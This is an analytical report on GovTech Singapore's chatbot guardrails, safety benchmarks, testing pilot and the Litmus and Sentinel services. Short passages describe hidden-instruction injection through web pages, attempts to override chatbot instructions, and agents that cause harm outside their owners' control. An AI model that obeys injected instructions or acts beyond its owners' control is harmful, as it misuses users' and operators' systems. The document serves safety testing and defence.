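LionGuard 2 averages about 80 across RabakBench's four languages. Two newer filters, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, average about 82 in Chua and colleagues' revised paper, mainly because both do much better on Tamil. Neither was in the LionGuard 2 comparison. LionGuard 2 still scores higher on Singlish and Chinese and has a much smaller classifier, so it may remain the more practical choice for an agency whose users write mostly in those languages.

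GovTech Singapore has also released LionGuard 2.1, which it last updated on 18 November 2025. It has about 849,000 parameters, the same number as LionGuard 2, so any improvement comes from something other than a bigger classifier. GovTech's list of models does not include test results for LionGuard 2.1.

### Tests and filters for other failures

The off-topic guardrail deals with requests that may be harmless but are outside a chatbot's purpose, such as asking a health policy assistant to write computer code. Developers usually have no real user messages before launch, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o invent them. It produced more than two million pairs of chatbot instructions and user requests, and the team trained two filters on a small part of these. The better filter reached an F1 of 99 on invented requests it had not seen, compared with 95 for simply instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic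 requests. On a separate jailbreaking test, the two filters scored 72 and 83. These scores are probably a better guide to how they handle unfamiliar messages.

MinorBench began with teachers' reports and anonymous logs from school chatbots, in which pupils had asked about sex, weapons and crime. Khoo and colleagues wrote 299 questions that a child might ask and put them to six models. GPT-4o-mini refused 4% of them when told only that it was a teaching assistant for children, and 97% when told to help 12-year-olds only with mathematics and to ignore anything irrelevant.

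A further instruction to keep answers safe and suitable for a 12-year-old lowered the refusal rate in all six models. The models may have given gentle answers instead of refusing, and the test counts most such answers as failures, though a teacher might not. The later child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026) also notes that no experts or parents validated MinorBench.

KnowOrNot tests chatbots that answer from a set of documents. Foo and colleagues use a language model to split the documents into single facts and write a question about each. They remove overlapping questions, then ask the chatbot each remaining question with the fact that answers it withheld. The chatbot should decline to answer. If it does answer, it is guessing or relying on what it learned in training, and a second model checks whether the answer is right. People don't have to write reference answers, but the method works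 only if the other facts don't reveal the answer.

As a demonstration, Foo and colleagues wrote 331 questions on Singapore's immigration, pension, health insurance and driving rules. A confident wrong answer from a government chatbot on these subjects could cause someone to lose money or a visa.

### The agent framework

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework starts from what an agent can do without supervision, such as searching the web, running code or making payments. It does not set separate rules for each tool, because many tools provide the same ability and such rules would soon be out of date. Each risk combines a source (a capability, or something in the agent's components or design), a way of failing and the possible harm, and comes with technical controls. For example, an agent that reads websites may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden on a page, so its developers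 should filter web content before the agent uses it. An organisation scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and must address those that reach the thresholds it has set. In one example, a hypothetical research agent has 38 possible risks, of which ten reach the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. Khoo and colleagues leave testing the risks and controls in practice to future work.

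## How the team tests government applications, and what is known of the results

The team has gone further with chatbots, trying out its method in an internal pilot on two that were about to open to the public. *Measuring What Matters*, a workshop paper from July 2025, describes the pilot and explains the method in enough detail for another organisation to copy, but includes very little about how the chatbots performed.

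### Deciding what counts as unsafe

The team first had to decide which answers a government chatbot should not give. It advises organisations to start from existing lists of AI risks, keep the risks that matter to them and check their selection with legal, product, technical and compliance staff. For example, a maker of aircraft parts may worry more about wrong technical details than about hateful text, while the reverse may be true for a company that offers a companion chatbot.

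For the pilot, the team chose three kinds of harm and divided them into twelve risks.

| Kind of harm | Risks | Why the team included it |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hateful, insulting, sexual or violent text; self-harm; other misconduct | It can distress users and damage the agency's reputation |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial, medical | People may trust a government chatbot and act on unqualified advice |
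| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, policies on race and religion | The public service should not appear to take sides |

Four of the risks have two levels of severity. The team recommends splitting a risk only where the levels would lead to different responses, such as a warning for a discriminatory remark and a ban for a call to violence. Its definition of hateful content follows Singapore law, including the characteristics that the Workplace Fairness Act protects.

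Many of the examples for advice and politics are ordinary questions, not attacks in the usual sense. One asks whether two common medicines are safe together, another asks which shares to buy, and a third asks for a summary of the day in Parliament. The team includes them because it thinks a public agency's chatbot should normally decline to answer them, so "unsafe" also covers answers that aren't the agency's place to give. Agencies can leave out tests that don't suit their product, such as the medical ones for a biology tutor.

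### From prompts to a score

The pilot had four steps.

1. The team assembled 1,600 basic prompts. It recommends aiming each prompt at a single risk, so that a failure is easy to interpret, and it includes Singlish in its own. It then used templates to turn the basic prompts into 33,600 harder variants, an average of 21 for each. The variants repeat the same 1,600 requests, so the larger set tests persistence more than it tests new subjects.
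2. It sent the prompts to each chatbot as a whole and collected the answers. This is "black-box" testing, in which the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out.
3. A language model read each answer and judged whether the chatbot had refused.
4. The team calculated the safety score, which is the number of safe answers divided by the number of prompts.

The third step needs a judge because ordinary content filters look for harmful text and would pass a polite, accurate answer about which shares to buy, even though the chatbot should have declined. The team therefore measures safety by whether the chatbot refuses. Testers can also detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or with a small trained classifier, but the team found that a language model worked best and used the same judge for both chatbots. The team advises others to check their judge against human labels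 but does not report how often its own judge agreed with people.

Counting refusals is cautious, but if someone writes that they feel life is not worth living, a kind answer could count as a failure. The team accepts this for some products, such as a refund chatbot whose owner doesn't want it to discuss self-harm at all. A chatbot that refused every request would score 100%, so the team says developers must measure usefulness separately.

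The following example, in which all the figures are invented, shows how the score works. An agency sends its chatbot 200 prompts.

| Kind of harm | Prompts | Safe answers | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Specialised advice | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Political content | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| All | 200 | 171 | 85.5% |

The chatbot answers two in five requests for advice that it should decline, which the overall score does not show. That score also depends on the mix of prompts. With 40 prompts on undesirable content, 130 on advice and 30 on politics, the same chatbot would give 143 safe answers and score 71.5%. The team does not ask for an even mix, since some risks are more common or more serious than others. Scores for two applications are therefore comparable only if both were tested with the same prompts.

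### Why the team tests whole applications

Much published safety testing examines a language model by itself. The team cites experiments in which a model became less safe after developers trained it further on harmless data, connected it to a document search or made small changes to its instructions. Agencies make such changes after the model's maker has finished testing. Guardrails can also make an application safer than its model, which a test of the model alone would miss.

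The AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing in Singapore, makes the same case in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, its report on a national testing pilot. It adds that the tolerable level of error depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service.

Black-box testing works on any chatbot, however its developers built it, but a failed test doesn't show whether the fault lies in the model, the instructions, the documents or the filters. Scores for each risk narrow the search, but the developers still have to find the cause.

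### How to read a score

A perfect score does not mean zero risk, because language models can answer the same question differently each time, new kinds of attack appear, and the judge makes mistakes. The team also aimed only for a rough check against simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user. It left multi-turn conversations, multilingual prompts and images for later work. The lack of multilingual tests is a serious gap in a country with four official languages.

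A poor score need not stop a launch either, because measures outside the chatbot can reduce the risk. Requiring a login, for example, limits who can reach the chatbot and may make people behave better. The team sets no general pass mark. It suggests that organisations treat their first results as a baseline, read through the failures and decide which ones they can tolerate. This is sensible for products that differ so much, but it also lets an agency under pressure to launch decide that its own score is good enough.

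The team does not name the two chatbots or publish their scores. It reports that they responded quite differently, that testing revealed risks early enough for developers to deal with them before release, and that stakeholders became more confident. Without scores from before and after the changes, readers cannot tell how much safer the chatbots became or whether the added confidence was justified.

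### From the pilot to Litmus and Sentinel

In the paper, the team says the pilot's success led to two shared services, Litmus for testing and Sentinel for guardrails. GovTech offers them together as AI Guardian. The timing is a little unclear because eCommerce Expo DMEXCO Asia's biography of Benjamin Goh, AI Guardian's founding product manager, dates AI Guardian to July 2024, a year before the paper. Either the pilot took place well before publication or work on the services began separately.

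The biography calls AI Guardian a division, and a photo caption in GovTech's 2024/2025 annual report lists the AI Guardian and Responsible AI teams separately. So the Responsible AI team seems to supply methods and filters while a product team runs the services, which fits GovTech's wider split between practices and products.

Agencies use Litmus to test applications before launch. Developers can run its tests from a website or build them into the automatic checks on each new version of their software. Automatic checks are useful because a small change to a chatbot's instructions can make it fail tests it previously passed. *Responsible AI* (2025), an article from the United Nations Development Programme, adds that Litmus also tests the underlying models and produces reports to help teams fix the problems found.

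Sentinel runs while people use the application and can flag, block or change harmful answers. According to GovTech Singapore's documentation, it checks for abusive text, attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, leaks of personal data and invented facts. LionGuard is one of its filters. Developers can adjust how strict the filters are, and Sentinel works with any language model.

The two are most useful together. For example, if Litmus shows that a chatbot gives medical advice, the agency can add a filter or rewrite the chatbot's instructions, then run the test again.

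### How widely agencies use them

The public record describes adoption mostly in words.

- In January 2025, Sentinel was in closed beta, available only to public officers and government applications.
- In August 2025, UNDP wrote that agencies were piloting both tools across a range of uses.
- Benjamin Goh's undated biography describes both as "gaining traction across government agencies".
- In April 2026, GovInsider reported that the guardrails built into PlatformAI were Sentinel's.

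None of these accounts gives the number of agencies, applications or tests. GovTech's 2024/2025 report has no usage figures in its entry on the tools either, although it lists five agencies and more than 289,000 pages for AISAY, a document reader. GovTech Singapore's *Media* page lists a newer annual report, published on 16 October 2026, which may have usage figures for the tools.

Demand for testing could be large. GovTech Singapore's *Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026) credits one initiative with enabling more than 22,000 public officers to build their own AI tools. Many of these tools may be small and for internal use only, but even a small share of them would far outnumber the two chatbots in the pilot.

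Khoo wrote in April 2026 that GovTech had put the method into operation through Litmus and Sentinel "for the entire Singapore public sector". This seems to conflict with GovTech's developer portal, which in November 2026 still labelled both "proof of concept", meaning an early version that shows an idea can work.

The "proof of concept" label is probably out of date. GovTech last updated both pages in May 2025, when the description matched UNDP's account of a pilot. The portal separately lists products that are ready for adoption, in GovTech Singapore's *General Availability Products*, so the label may refer to a formal stage that nobody has revised. Khoo's phrase most naturally describes whom the services are for, and a service can be open to every agency even if only some use it.

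The evidence of routine use is stronger for Sentinel than for Litmus. PlatformAI includes Sentinel by default, but there is no similar sign that Litmus tests have become routine. GovTech was also still building in this area in April 2026, when it advertised in the job notice *Lead/Senior Product Manager (AI Safety & Governance), PlatformAI* for someone to develop automated tests and guardrails, along with dashboards giving a single view of AI compliance across the government. If those dashboards did not yet exist, GovTech may not have known how many applications had been tested.

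### Whether anyone outside GovTech checks

GovTech builds AI products for agencies and also supplies the tests for those products. Its testers may therefore hesitate to fail a colleague's product, or may share its builders' blind spots. Staff overlap with the National AI Group adds to the concern, because Benjamin Goh's post there involves promoting AI use in the public service.

Outsiders can read and dispute the published risk definitions and scoring rule, but they cannot rerun the pilot, because the prompts are an internal benchmark and the chatbots are not named. There is a good reason to keep the prompts private, since a model trained on them may pass the test without being safe. The team could still share them with an outside auditor in confidence.

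GovTech already accepts outside scrutiny of its cybersecurity. GovInsider reports that agencies can hire private testers through a bulk contract, and that hackers invited to look for weaknesses have found more than 1,000 since 2018. There appears to be no public outside audit of the safety of any chatbot the team has tested.

A national scheme has shown that such audits are feasible. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* reports that by May 2025 the foundation and IMDA had paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers. The foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two outside firms tested AskMax, the chatbot of one of those organisations, the operator of Changi Airport. PRISM Eval ran automated attacks on the chatbot and graded its answers from -2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. Unlike a count of refusals, this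 scale distinguishes a vague lapse from a dangerous answer. Guardrails AI simulated realistic customer questions across the subjects the chatbot covers.

From August 2025, GovTech also spent about four months with Google, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore trying out AI agents on several tasks, including chatbot safety tests. The Cyber Security Agency's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agents could test reliably at scale in various languages, though they were "not entirely error free". Such agents could help fill the language gap in the pilot, but the trial evaluated a way of testing and did not audit or certify any government chatbot.

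The team's public benchmark, *Responsible AI Bench*, has a similar limit because it doesn't score the applications that agencies have built, where GovTech Singapore's own independence is in question. By August 2026 the benchmark covered 79 models and eight guardrails. GovTech describes it as an independent evaluation, and GovTech is independent of the companies that make most of those models.

Agencies can also follow IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that IMDA prepared with help from GovTech's experts and feedback from more than 60 companies. The private testers that IMDA accredited in October 2026 could also audit a government chatbot if an agency asked them to.

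### The focus on present-day harms

The team advises organisations to focus on concrete harms that are possible now. It says that existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future, matters for long-term governance but offers little practical guidance today. A critic could reply that a government that tests only for familiar harms may be unprepared for rarer and much worse ones.

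The team's position is the stronger one for the chatbots in the pilot. A chatbot that can only answer questions about public services has few ways to cause a catastrophe, but it can easily give someone bad medical advice. The companies that build the most capable models are also better placed to test them for dangerous abilities, and the team does not intend its own tests to replace theirs. That division of work depends on the companies testing thoroughly, which an agency can't confirm by sending prompts to its own chatbot.

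The argument is weaker for agents. In the pilot, the team judged only written answers, but an agent can also send a payment, change a record or run code. An agent might refuse a harmful request in words and still do damage while carrying out an ordinary one. The Australian database break-in of October 2026 also showed that agents acting outside their owners' control already cause harm. The team's agent framework addresses such risks, but the pilot's safety score cannot measure them.
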